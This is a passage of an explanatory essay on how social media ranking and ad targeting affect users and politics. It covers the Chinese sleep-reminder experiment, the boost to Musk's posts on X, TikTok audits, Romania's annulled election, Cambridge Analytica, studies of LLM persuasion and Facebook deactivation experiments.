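In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps asked 28 celebrities to record friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, the app raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. It stopped raising the scores for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

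Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the treated group's use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Only about 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the whole difference came from people who saw a reminder because of the bonus, their night-time use almost doubled. Eight weeks after the campaign, the treated group's night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

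Luo and colleagues think the reminders gave the system data it lacked about users. Suppose the system estimates that someone will finish 5% of celebrity videos, when the true figure is 30%, and it shows a category only if the estimate is at least 10% (these figures are invented). It rarely shows the person a celebrity video, so the estimate is rarely corrected. The bonus puts one in the feed, the person watches it, and the estimate rises past 10%. The system then shows more celebrity videos and related entertainment, and each one the person watches supports the new estimate. Luo and colleagues call this process forced exploration.

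On this account, the system learned that people liked watching celebrities and ignored the advice to go to bed.

In the eight weeks after the campaign, games gained about 3.9% relative to their usual share of recommendations and animation about 2.5%, while books lost 2.4% and current affairs 1.3%. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the campaign tended to gain the most. Viewing of live streams, which the bonus did not affect, stayed the same.

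The evidence that the system's learning caused the extra use is still indirect. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in those eight weeks, less than we would expect if the system had learned that people liked it. The change in use could also have caused part of the change in the feed. If people who watch at 2 a.m. tend to get more games, a group that stays up later will see more games even if the system has learned nothing new about them. The evidence that late-night use increased is stronger, because it comes from a large random comparison, and people who never opened the app at night showed no effect.

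A platform's managers could misjudge a safety measure like this reminder if they only counted how many people saw the videos, which would have made the campaign look successful. Protecting users' welfare usually conflicts with profit, but this measure, which was meant to protect people from excessive use, increased the activity that the app earns money from.

### Why a platform might keep its ranking anyway

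In these experiments, the conflict between profit and social cost appears on Facebook and Reddit, and on X when Piccardi and colleagues pushed hostile posts down. Four of the five Challenge rankings showed no such conflict on X. So a company that cared only about engagement would have some reason to try several of these rankings on X, but little reason to try most of them on Facebook.

A loss that looks small to researchers can be large to a company. A 1% fall in advertising revenue would have cost Meta about $466 million in the second quarter of 2025. The experiments measured minutes and clicks, not revenue, so a company would have to run its own test to find out how much money it would lose. The benefit of a less divided country goes mostly to people who pay the platform nothing. The engagement tax that Germano and colleagues propose would reduce the amount a company stands to lose.

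Even a change that didn't reduce activity would need someone inside the company to argue for it. Facebook was slow to stop rewarding angry reactions, although users were no less active once it did. Demoting hostile posts also carries a political risk that ignoring angry reactions does not. If one party's politicians wrote more of the posts classified as hostile, they would lose more reach and could accuse the platform of bias, even if it applied the same rule to everyone.

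Researchers disagree about how long maximizing engagement will stay profitable. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, Jason Burton, who ran another experiment with alternative feeds, suggests that such feeds challenge the idea that social media must be driven by engagement to be viable. The university notes, however, that platforms may hesitate to adopt anything that threatens their business. In Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, William Brady, one of the researchers behind the Bluesky experiment, argues that focusing on short-term engagement has been very profitable but is starting to bring diminishing returns as people begin to use social media less.

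Some members of the Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose feeds like the ones in the experiment. This avoids the need to persuade a large platform, but it changes who gets the feeds. The experiment assigned rankings at random, whereas people who seek out a less hostile feed may be the ones who need it least.

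## Evidence that feeds and targeting serve political ends

Someone who wants to win an election could reorder posts as easily as the researchers who wanted to calm people down. A platform's owner can change the ranking directly, a government can pressure the owner or run fake accounts, and a campaign can buy advertisements. To show that any of them succeeded, we need evidence that someone meant to influence politics, that people saw different things as a result, and that this changed opinions or votes. Most public accusations include only part of that evidence.

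### The 2023 boost to Elon Musk's posts

In February 2023 Elon Musk and President Joe Biden both posted support for the same team in the Super Bowl. Biden's post drew nearly 29 million views and Musk's about 9.1 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which draws on interviews and internal documents, Twitter then put about 80 people to work on increasing Musk's reach, and his deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix it. By the next afternoon Twitter was multiplying the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. The new code also exempted him from the rule that stops one account from filling a feed.

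A multiplier that large makes the model's predictions almost irrelevant. A post that the model scored at 0.001 would rise to 1, well above the insult's score of 0.30 in the first ranking example. Paying accounts got a multiplier of at most four that year.

*Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk called the article bogus and blamed a disgruntled employee. He said that his likes and views over six months, relative to his followers, showed no boost, and that a bug had briefly made replies as prominent as ordinary posts. Such a bug could have made a frequent replier like Musk unusually visible, but it doesn't explain the code Platformer's sources described. The reporters stood by their story. On the Tuesday, Musk had asked users to be patient while the company adjusted the "algorithm".

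The report is good evidence that Musk wanted more attention, and weaker evidence of a political aim. The dispute began with a post about football, and Platformer reports that he had recently fired an engineer who told him that public interest in him was falling. Some engineers also believed that his posts were appearing only about half as often as they should, so part of the work may have fixed a real fault. One internal estimate was that over 90% of his followers now saw his posts. Nobody measured whether the added exposure changed anyone's opinion.

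### The jump in July 2024

Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared Musk's engagement before and after that date with that of other prominent political accounts, from Tucker Carlson to Bernie Sanders. The last column gives Musk's growth relative to theirs.

| Measure | Musk | Comparison accounts | Musk's extra growth |
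|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 52% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | 34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 24% |

Researchers suspect that X changed its algorithm in Musk's favour. They found that conservative accounts gained more visibility than progressive ones. X did not respond to a request for comment on the research.

Audience interest could explain much of this. Musk had just become one of the most prominent supporters of a candidate who had survived a shooting, and Biden left the race eight days later, so the timing of the jump can't show whether it came from a change in the code or from interest in the news. Engagement also rose for every account in the comparison, which the paper's abstract, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, attributes to possible platform-wide changes.

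The figures imply that Musk's likes per view rose by about 20%, against 46% for the other accounts. This gap slightly favors a boost, because his likes per view should have kept up if his existing audience had become keener. X's ranking could have caused the gap by showing his posts to less interested people, but a news story could also have caused it by making people who disliked him curious. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need X's ranking scores for his posts, or copies of many users' feeds from before and after the endorsement.

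### What the French and European inquiries have produced

Investigators can demand records that researchers can't. A French inquiry into X began in early 2025 after complaints by members of parliament, and police searched the company's French offices in February 2026 (Morales, *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*, 2026). Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May, the Paris prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and several of his companies under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The suspected offences include abuse of algorithms. Musk has called the case politically motivated.

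AFP's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026) reported that in October French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot publicly accused Musk of harassing European leaders to shape their countries' debates. Musk has 241.5 million followers, so he can do much of this just by posting. The accusation doesn't show that anyone altered the ranking of posts, which would take separate evidence.

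The European Commission opened its own inquiry into X in December 2023, and in January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about recent changes to its recommender. A year later it extended the inquiry to cover X's switch to a ranking system based on Grok, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Like the cases against TikTok, this one depends on how well the company assessed and reduced risks, so neither outcome would necessarily show whether the feed has a slant or whether Musk caused it.

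On the same day, the Commission opened a separate case about sexualised images made with Grok. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok as a risk. In December 2026 the Grok case was still undecided, and neither the French nor the European authorities had published a finding that X's ranking favoured a political side.

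An owner's boost could do harm even if it changed no votes. In *Democracy Needs Reach*, Brown (2026) argues that citizens need roughly equal opportunities to influence politics, and that reach, like campaign money, is one of the resources they need to do so. Brown cites research in which the top 1% of Twitter users received more attention than everyone else combined, and proposes that platforms guarantee each verified account a minimum number of recommendations for a few political posts a week. Readers would then see some posts that neither their behaviour nor their stated preferences would have selected.

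### What is known about China and TikTok

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, and the Chinese government has power over it. There is also evidence that TikTok staff have manually changed how widely videos are shown. In 2019 the Guardian published leaked guidelines requiring moderators to remove or limit videos about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings and Tibetan independence. ByteDance said it had already withdrawn them. In 2023 Forbes described a tool called "heating", which lets employees show chosen videos to more people. Heated videos made up an estimated 1–2% of daily views, according to an internal document. Staff used the tool largely to attract creators and brands, but it could also be used to influence politics.

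When ByteDance challenged a US law that required it to sell TikTok's American business or close it, the US government told the court it had no specific information that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, but argued that China could do so in future. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, mainly because of the risk to users' data.

Studies of exposure have struggled to separate suppression from other differences between platforms. The Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies online manipulation, compared sixty hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in 2023 and found that topics sensitive to China were much rarer on TikTok. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) object that the comparison used lifetime totals and did not adjust for the platforms' ages or audiences. Instagram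 is several years older, so a protest that happened before TikTok became popular would have more posts on Instagram even without censorship.

A later study by the institute, *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs about China* (Finkelstein et al., 2025), offers a better test. It used new accounts to search for terms such as "Tibet" and "Uyghur". Videos critical of China's government drew far more likes and comments than favourable ones, but TikTok's search returned far more of the favourable ones. A system that ranked only for engagement would probably not do this. However, these results come from search, not the For You feed, and people working for China could have uploaded many of the favourable videos without TikTok's help. In a survey, heavy TikTok users also rated China's human rights record more favourably, but people who already liked China may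 have been more willing to use the app.

### TikTok's new American owners

In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American business. Its responsibilities include retraining the algorithm on American users' data. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump, and Abu Dhabi's government backs MGX. The deal reduced China's possible influence but gave some control to other politically connected owners. Within days, users complained that TikTok was hiding videos critical of Trump and of immigration officers. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre.

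Ibrahim and Girmay collected data that bear on such complaints. For most of April 2026 they recorded the public counters on 2,753 videos every hour. The videos came from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three topics: Trump, Israel and Palestine, and US immigration enforcement. They compared the sides using Cliff's delta:

δ = share of pairs in which the establishment account scores higher − share in which it scores lower

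Each pair contains one "establishment" account (pro-Trump or pro-Israel) and one "oppositional" account (anti-Trump or pro-Palestinian). If there is no difference, δ is 0.

| Topic | Views per follower: δ | 95% confidence interval | Reactions per view: δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 0.08 | −0.34 to 0.49 | −0.51 |
| Israel and Palestine | 0.06 | −0.41 to 0.51 | −0.64 |

Reach hardly differed, but oppositional videos got more reactions per view. On Israel and Palestine, the oppositional account had the higher reaction rate in about 82% of pairs (δ = −0.64). Immigration enforcement, the subject of many of the complaints, had too few videos for a useful comparison.

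The audit also shows how easily researchers can find suppression that isn't there. When Ibrahim and Girmay treated every hourly count as a separate observation, they found a gap in reach that seemed impossible to explain by chance. But two counts of the same video an hour apart are nearly identical, so they aren't independent evidence. When they shuffled the political labels at random to remove any real effect, the hourly test still produced a significant gap 95% of the time, compared with about 4% when they tested whole accounts. The two sides also differed in more than their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account was 3.6 times as large as the typical pro-Israel one, and most of its posts were in Arabic.

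The result rules out only large differences. At the upper end of the interval for Trump, the pro-Trump account would have more views per follower in about three pairs out of four, and a campaign would care about a much smaller advantage. Equal reach is also slightly odd if oppositional videos were more engaging, because an engagement-based feed should have shown them to more people. Ibrahim and Girmay accept that a platform could be demoting videos that provoke strong reactions, but they think keener audiences are the more likely explanation. TikTok's counters are also worldwide totals, so they mix views from the American feed with views from feeds that the new owners don't control.

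### Romania's annulled election

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had reported no campaign spending, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. The sitting president then released intelligence documents describing some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and about $381,000 that one TikTok user had paid to people who promoted Georgescu. The Constitutional Court annulled the election two days after the documents were released.

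Fake accounts can manipulate a feed without any help from the platform's owner, because the ranking system counts a comment as a sign of interest whoever wrote it. If 1,000 real viewers leave 20 comments on a video, the comment rate is 2%. Adding 200 fake accounts that each watch and comment once raises the rate to 220 out of 1,200, or about 18%, which can lead the system to show the video to more real people.

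There is fairly good evidence that the promotion was coordinated. TikTok later reported removing a network of more than 27,000 accounts that had used a seller of fake engagement. It is less clear who was behind the campaign. The documents compared it to Russian operations elsewhere but did not show who had ordered it. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one influencer campaign to money from the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival whose message Georgescu's supporters seem to have taken over. Some of the promotion that helped Georgescu may therefore have been accidental.

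Nobody has shown how many votes TikTok changed. Georgescu's support came partly from anger with the established parties. In the May 2025 rerun, held without Georgescu, the nationalist George Simion won 41% of the first-round vote but lost the runoff. His first-round result suggests that much of the demand for such a candidate was real. The Venice Commission, which advises European countries on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone, and noted that it is hard to prove an online campaign changed a result.

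In December 2024, the EU opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks. The investigation was still open in early 2026, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

### What Cambridge Analytica could predict

A campaign without fake accounts or a sympathetic platform owner can still pay to reach particular voters. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, said it could target voters by personality. In 2014 it worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist whose app gave people a personality test and collected data from their and their friends' Facebook profiles. About 270,000 people installed the app, and Facebook estimated that the app had exposed data on up to 87 million. The consultancy later worked for Ted Cruz's and then Trump's presidential campaigns.

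The approach grew out of academic research. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used data from about 58,000 volunteers. They made a huge table of people and the Facebook pages they had liked, compressed it to 100 numbers per person, and looked for the combination of those numbers that best predicted each trait. The table shows how closely the predictions matched personality tests. The last column, calculated from the correlations, shows how often such a model would put someone in the correct half of the population:

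share correct = ½ + arcsin(correlation) / π

| Trait | Correlation with test score | Placed in the correct half |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 64% |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 63% |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 60% |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 59% |

Suppose an ad persuades 1.5% of people whose personality it suits and 0.5% of everyone else (invented figures), and a campaign has one version for introverts and another for extraverts. Assigning the versions at random would persuade 1% of the audience. Perfect knowledge of personality would raise that to 1.5%, but a model that is right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, would raise it only to 1.13%. Later models were more accurate. In a 2015 study, predictions from page likes had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's own test results, slightly higher than that of their friends' judgements.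 A correlation of 0.56 would still put only about 69% of people in the correct half for a trait.

Page likes were much better for predicting which group someone belonged to. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the 2013 model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time, and it did the same for a Black user and a white user 95% of the time.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated Cambridge Analytica and concluded in October 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else, and its own staff had doubts about what it was telling clients. The regulator found no significant involvement by the company in the Brexit referendum. It had already fined Facebook £500,000 for failing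 to protect users' data, which harmed them whether or not the predictions worked.

There is good evidence of intent and of a serious breach of privacy, but none that personality targeting decided an election. The best-known support for the method is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017). They reached about 3.5 million people with product ads and report that ads matched to personality drew up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson replied in 2018 that Facebook had chosen which members of each audience saw each ad, so the people who saw matched and mismatched ads may have differed from the start.

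### How much targeting adds to persuasion

Survey experiments avoid that problem because the researchers decide who sees what. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested many political ads, trained a model to choose the best one for each kind of person, and then tried its choices on new people. When all the ads were about the same issue, targeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives, which included showing everyone the ad that had tested best. The gain appeared mainly on one of the two issues tested. Choosing ads by a single characteristic, such as party, worked as well as using several.

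Even if targeting made political ads 70% more persuasive, their effect would still be small. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political ads and found that seeing one moved vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points on average. A 70% increase would bring that to about 1.2 points among people who had just watched the ad. That could matter in a close race, but most voters watch ads less attentively than study participants do, and opponents advertise too.

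Language models make it easy to write a separate message for each person, but the tailoring has mostly added little persuasive effect. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) showed 8,587 people messages written by GPT-4. Messages tailored to the reader's demographic and political profile moved opinions by 4.8 percentage points and untargeted ones by 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

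Conversation might give a model more chances to use personal information. In an experiment reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age and political party, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than with a human debater, though the confidence interval ran from 26% to 161%. Without those details, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human.

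*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, found a smaller role for personal data. In the study, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation added less than a percentage point to the models' persuasive effect. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to include a lot of information in its answers also made it considerably more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign could therefore gain more by using a persuasive model that makes false claims to everyone than by profiling each voter accurately.

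### Why reaching opponents costs more

Within the audience a campaign has chosen, Facebook uses an auction to decide who sees the ad. For each space in the feed, the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance of the desired action + ad quality

The estimated chance comes from a user model much like the one that ranks posts. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms: The Hidden Arbiters of Political Messaging* (first released in 2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested how this affects political ads. They ran ads for Trump and for Bernie Sanders, targeting the same audiences with the same budgets. Facebook delivered each ad disproportionately to people it classed as sympathetic, and charged more to reach the others.

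An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a Sanders ad must reach a total value of $12 per thousand views to win. The system adds $4 for relevance for people it classes as liberal, so the campaign pays $8. It adds only $1 for conservatives, so the campaign pays $11. With $1,000, the campaign can buy 125,000 views among liberals but only about 91,000 among conservatives.

Ali and colleagues tested whether delivery was skewed only because Facebook had learned that people reacted badly to the other side's ads. They ran neutral-looking ads with links that showed Facebook's automatic checks a candidate's web page but showed people who clicked general voting information. Delivery was still skewed, so the system was acting on its own classification of the ad. Facebook responded that ads should be relevant to the people who see them and that campaigns can reach the audiences they want with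 the right targeting and budget.

Relevant ads are good for profit because people tolerate them more and click on them more often. But pricing ads by relevance makes it cheaper for campaigns to rally supporters than to persuade opponents, even if nobody at the company wants that result. If the user model is based only on past behaviour, a campaign may also have to pay extra to reach an undecided voter who reads the other side's posts.

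The same process can favour some parties over others. *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 80,000 ads from Germany's 2021 election, with over 1.1 billion views in total, and found that populist parties got more views per euro. The parties designed their own ads, so part of the difference may be because populist ads were more engaging or their audiences were cheaper to reach. Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU in October 2025, when new transparency rules took effect. European campaigns on its platforms now depend more on unpaid posts, where engagement-based ranking determines their reach.

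### When a rough guess is enough

Poor prediction protects voters mainly from messages that depend on knowing them well, and does little to protect them when a campaign only needs to know their likely party or race. In 2020 Channel 4 News obtained a database from Trump's 2016 campaign that sorted almost 200 million Americans into categories. One category, "Deterrence", contained people who the campaign hoped would not vote. It included 3.5 million Black Americans, who made up a much larger share of the category than of the population. The campaign denied targeting people to keep them from voting. The label is evidence of intent, but the database didn't show which ads each person saw or whether they voted.

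*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports on an $8.9 million campaign against Trump in 2020. The campaign withheld its ads from a random group, and the researchers checked public records to see who had voted. On average, the ads had no detectable effect on turnout. They raised it by an estimated 0.4 percentage points among people a model classed as leaning towards Biden, and lowered it by an estimated 0.3 points among those classed as leaning towards Trump. The difference between the two effects was only just statistically significant.

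A rough score for party support was enough to reveal that difference, and a campaign could use such a score to show the ads only to the voters on whom they work. If the ads reached a million likely Biden voters, a rise of 0.4 points would mean 4,000 more votes, which is a tiny effect for so many ads but more than the margin in some contested states. An owner who multiplies an account's score by 1,000, or an operator who buys 25,000 fake accounts, doesn't need predictions about individual voters.

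## Evidence of harm across whole societies

Researchers can't withhold social media from a random half of the world's countries, as a campaign can withhold advertising from some voters to test it, so evidence about whole societies has to come from rougher comparisons. Researchers have paid people to leave Facebook, compared colleges that got it early with those that got it late, and checked what happened in German towns when the internet failed.

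### What an experiment on individuals leaves out

Germano and colleagues object that experiments on individual feeds miss any effect that is equal in the treatment and control groups. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ranking adds 1 point to the average user's dislike of the other party through the user's own feed, and 4 more because politicians and journalists have learned to write more angrily. Researchers who switch half their volunteers to a chronological feed will measure 1 point at most. The effect they miss could also be zero, or it could even be a benefit if social media has forced politicians to answer critics they used to ignore.

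Slow effects are also hard to detect because the platforms' long-running comparisons with chronological feeds, which Cunningham and colleagues summarised, measure how much people used the platform but not what they thought of their opponents.

### How ranking could change what people post

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that researchers should also study how ranking affects the people who post. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience. Posters learn which messages spread, and the supply of information available to everyone gradually changes. If so, ranking could cause serious harm even if its effects on individual readers are weak. The article is a commentary, so the evidence for each step has to come from elsewhere.

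The first step is the least controversial. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms* explains that an algorithmic feed doesn't simply deliver a post to its author's subscribers. Two posts by the same author can therefore reach very different audiences, and the author can see which did better.

Evidence for the second step comes from *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, which followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets. The researchers trained a program to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong together with blame or a wish to punish. When a user's outraged tweets drew twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The estimate accounts for how much the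 person tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets got.

An increase of 2–3% is small, and compounding it daily would greatly overstate the effect. Brady and colleagues found that the effect shrank as people gained experience of posting. Long-time users may have already adjusted, in which case the study understates the total change. People also copied those around them. Users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage is common, responded less to likes and shares. Two smaller experiments in a simulated Twitter, with 240 people in total, supported the claim that feedback causes the change.

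Likes and shares also exist on chronological feeds, so this is evidence about the effect of feedback, and ranking contributes only by increasing that feedback. Suppose 2% of viewers like an outraged post and 1% like a calm one. If each reaches 500 people, the outraged post gets 10 likes and the calm one gets 5. If ranking doubles the outraged post's audience, it gets 20 likes, and the poster sees four times as many likes for outrage instead of twice as many. The study didn't vary the ranking, but Molly Crockett, its senior author, calls amplified outrage a clear consequence of a business model that optimises for engagement in the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*.

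*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform, in which ranking posts by engagement interfered with people's ability to learn what is normal in a group. Readers also misjudge the posts they see. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote a tweet, and asked other people to guess. The guesses were too high. Someone who matches their tone to the mood they perceive in the group would then be copying an exaggeration.

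Nobody has shown every step, on a real platform, from a change in ranking to a change in what people in a country post. The closest evidence is what European political parties told Facebook about their own posts after its 2018 ranking change, though the parties had a reason to blame the company.

### Paying people for engagement

Platforms also pay some posters directly. X began sharing advertising revenue with creators in July 2023. It first based the payments on ads shown among the replies to a creator's posts, and in October 2024 it announced that it would base them on engagement from its paying subscribers. In the earlier example, the insult draws ten replies per thousand views and the pleasant post draws two, so a creator who earns money from replies has reason to prefer insults even if the ranking treats both posts alike. X stops paying for a post once other users have attached a correction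 to it. This makes falsehoods less profitable, but creators can still earn just as much by provoking quarrels.

The BBC reported in October 2024 that X users who spread election misinformation and AI-generated images said they had earned hundreds or thousands of dollars from the site. The report shows that the financial incentive reached these users, but not how many posts it led to.

A stronger hint comes from Myanmar, where MIT Technology Review examined which websites drew the most engagement on Facebook. In 2015, six of the top ten belonged to legitimate news organisations. In 2016 Facebook opened Instant Articles, which let publishers earn advertising money from articles hosted on Facebook. In 2017 only two of the top ten were legitimate, and by 2018 none were, as clickbait and fake news sites had replaced them. A list of ten sites is a crude measure, and other things were changing in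 Myanmar, but the shift is much larger than anything a feed experiment has found. It also depended on both ranking and payment, because clickbait sites earn money only if people see their articles.

### Paying people to leave

The most direct way to measure how a platform affects its users is to pay some of them to stop using it. In 2018 economists paid Americans to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the midterm elections. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) used the same method on a much larger scale, with Meta's cooperation, in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*.

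The researchers recruited people who used Facebook or Instagram for more than 15 minutes a day and offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off that platform for six weeks. The rest, the control group, got $25 to stay off for one week, so everyone experienced quitting and the comparison covers the remaining five weeks. The $150 offer cut the share of people using the platform on a given day by about 83% relative to the control group.

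*Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) describes a smaller experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina. It lasted one week in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when people talk about the war of the 1990s more than usual. People who stayed off Facebook thought worse of other ethnic groups than people who kept using it, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

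| Effect of leaving (SD) | US 2018, Facebook | US 2020, Facebook | US 2020, Instagram | Bosnia 2019, Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,897 | 19,857 | 15,585 | 353 |
| Dislike of the other party or ethnic group | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.24 |
| Polarisation on issues | −0.10 | Within 0.04 of zero | Within 0.04 of zero | Not measured |
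| Knowledge of the news | −0.19 | −0.10 | No clear change in overall knowledge | −0.27 |
| Well-being | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.18 (not significant) |

The 2020 estimates for dislike of the other party are borderline significant. The interval for Facebook runs from −0.062 to almost exactly zero, and the effect meets the usual threshold only before adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Allcott and colleagues cite a growth rate of 0.021 SD a year for American affective polarisation. At that rate, leaving Facebook for five weeks would have undone about a year and a half of growth. The well-being figures for 2020 come from a later paper on the same experiment.

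These numbers also help estimate the effect of ranking, because people who leave a platform leave its algorithm too. If Facebook as a whole added only a few hundredths of a standard deviation to someone's hostility over five weeks, its ranking can't have added much more in that time, unless the rest of Facebook was making people friendlier. The experiment didn't remove all ranked feeds, though. People who left Instagram spent about 8 more minutes a day on other social apps, roughly half of the 16 minutes they would have spent on Instagram.

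Leaving also had drawbacks. People took part in politics less, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions, and those who left Facebook were worse at telling real news events from invented ones. They were slightly better at spotting misinformation, by 0.04 SD, but this was not significant after the same allowance for multiple tests. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced support for Trump, by an amount equal to 1.3% of Trump voters switching to Biden, but this result just missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

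Few people accept an offer of $150 to leave Facebook. Meta invited 10.6 million users, and 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to leave. People who would refuse are probably the most attached to the platform.

Asimovic and colleagues' result depends on what people did with the freed time. Many spent it with friends and family, who mostly belonged to their own ethnic group. Hostility rose among people in ethnically uniform towns, while people in mixed towns showed no effect. For someone whose neighbours all share one version of the war, Facebook may offer the only contact with other versions. Asimovic and colleagues thought of this explanation after seeing the data. The sample was also small, and more people dropped out after being told to leave Facebook than after being told they could stay.

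Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023) repeated the experiment in Cyprus for *Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting*. The abstract in *Bosnia and Herzegovina*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports no detectable effect on attitudes overall, although the contrast between mixed and uniform surroundings reappeared among people who took part in 2021. Leaving Facebook reduced anxiety, as it had in Bosnia (by 0.37 SD) and the United States. Quitting therefore reduces anxiety more dependably than it improves feelings towards opponents.

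Two recent studies of false beliefs also found small individual effects. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) describes an experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. The reduction did not measurably change their belief in false claims or their polarisation, even among those who had seen the most misinformation beforehand. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined surveys with records of Americans' online activity during the 2020 election and the pandemic. Heavier use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significantly worse ability to tell true claims from false ones. But both studies compare people within the same country, so neither can detect the effect of a rumour that spread on social media and then reached everyone through television.

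### Facebook arrives at college

A product's roll-out can show its effects on a whole community, including people who don't use it. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the dates Facebook reached each college to a large survey of students' health. It used a difference-in-differences design to compare colleges that had just got Facebook with colleges that did not have it yet.

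When Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations on an index of symptoms, roughly a fifth of the estimated effect of losing a job. More students also said that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. According to Braghieri and colleagues, the most likely cause is that Facebook encouraged students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

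The design would fail if students' symptoms were already following a different trend at the colleges that got Facebook first. Those colleges were more selective on average, but the method allows for fixed differences between colleges. Students may also have become more willing to report symptoms.

Facebook had no News Feed until September 2006. During the roll-out, students looked at one another's profiles page by page, and no algorithm chose what they saw. If the estimate is right, Facebook harmed students' mental health before it ranked anything. Today's feeds may do more damage, as plaintiffs in the addictive-design trials argue, but we can't tell from this study how much of the damage comes from ranking.

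### Refugees in Germany

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) studied 3,335 incidents against refugees in Germany between January 2015 and early 2017. Most involved damage to refugee homes, but there were also 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. They counted the posts mentioning refugees each week on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that let anyone post there. They also estimated the share of each municipality's population that was active on the page.

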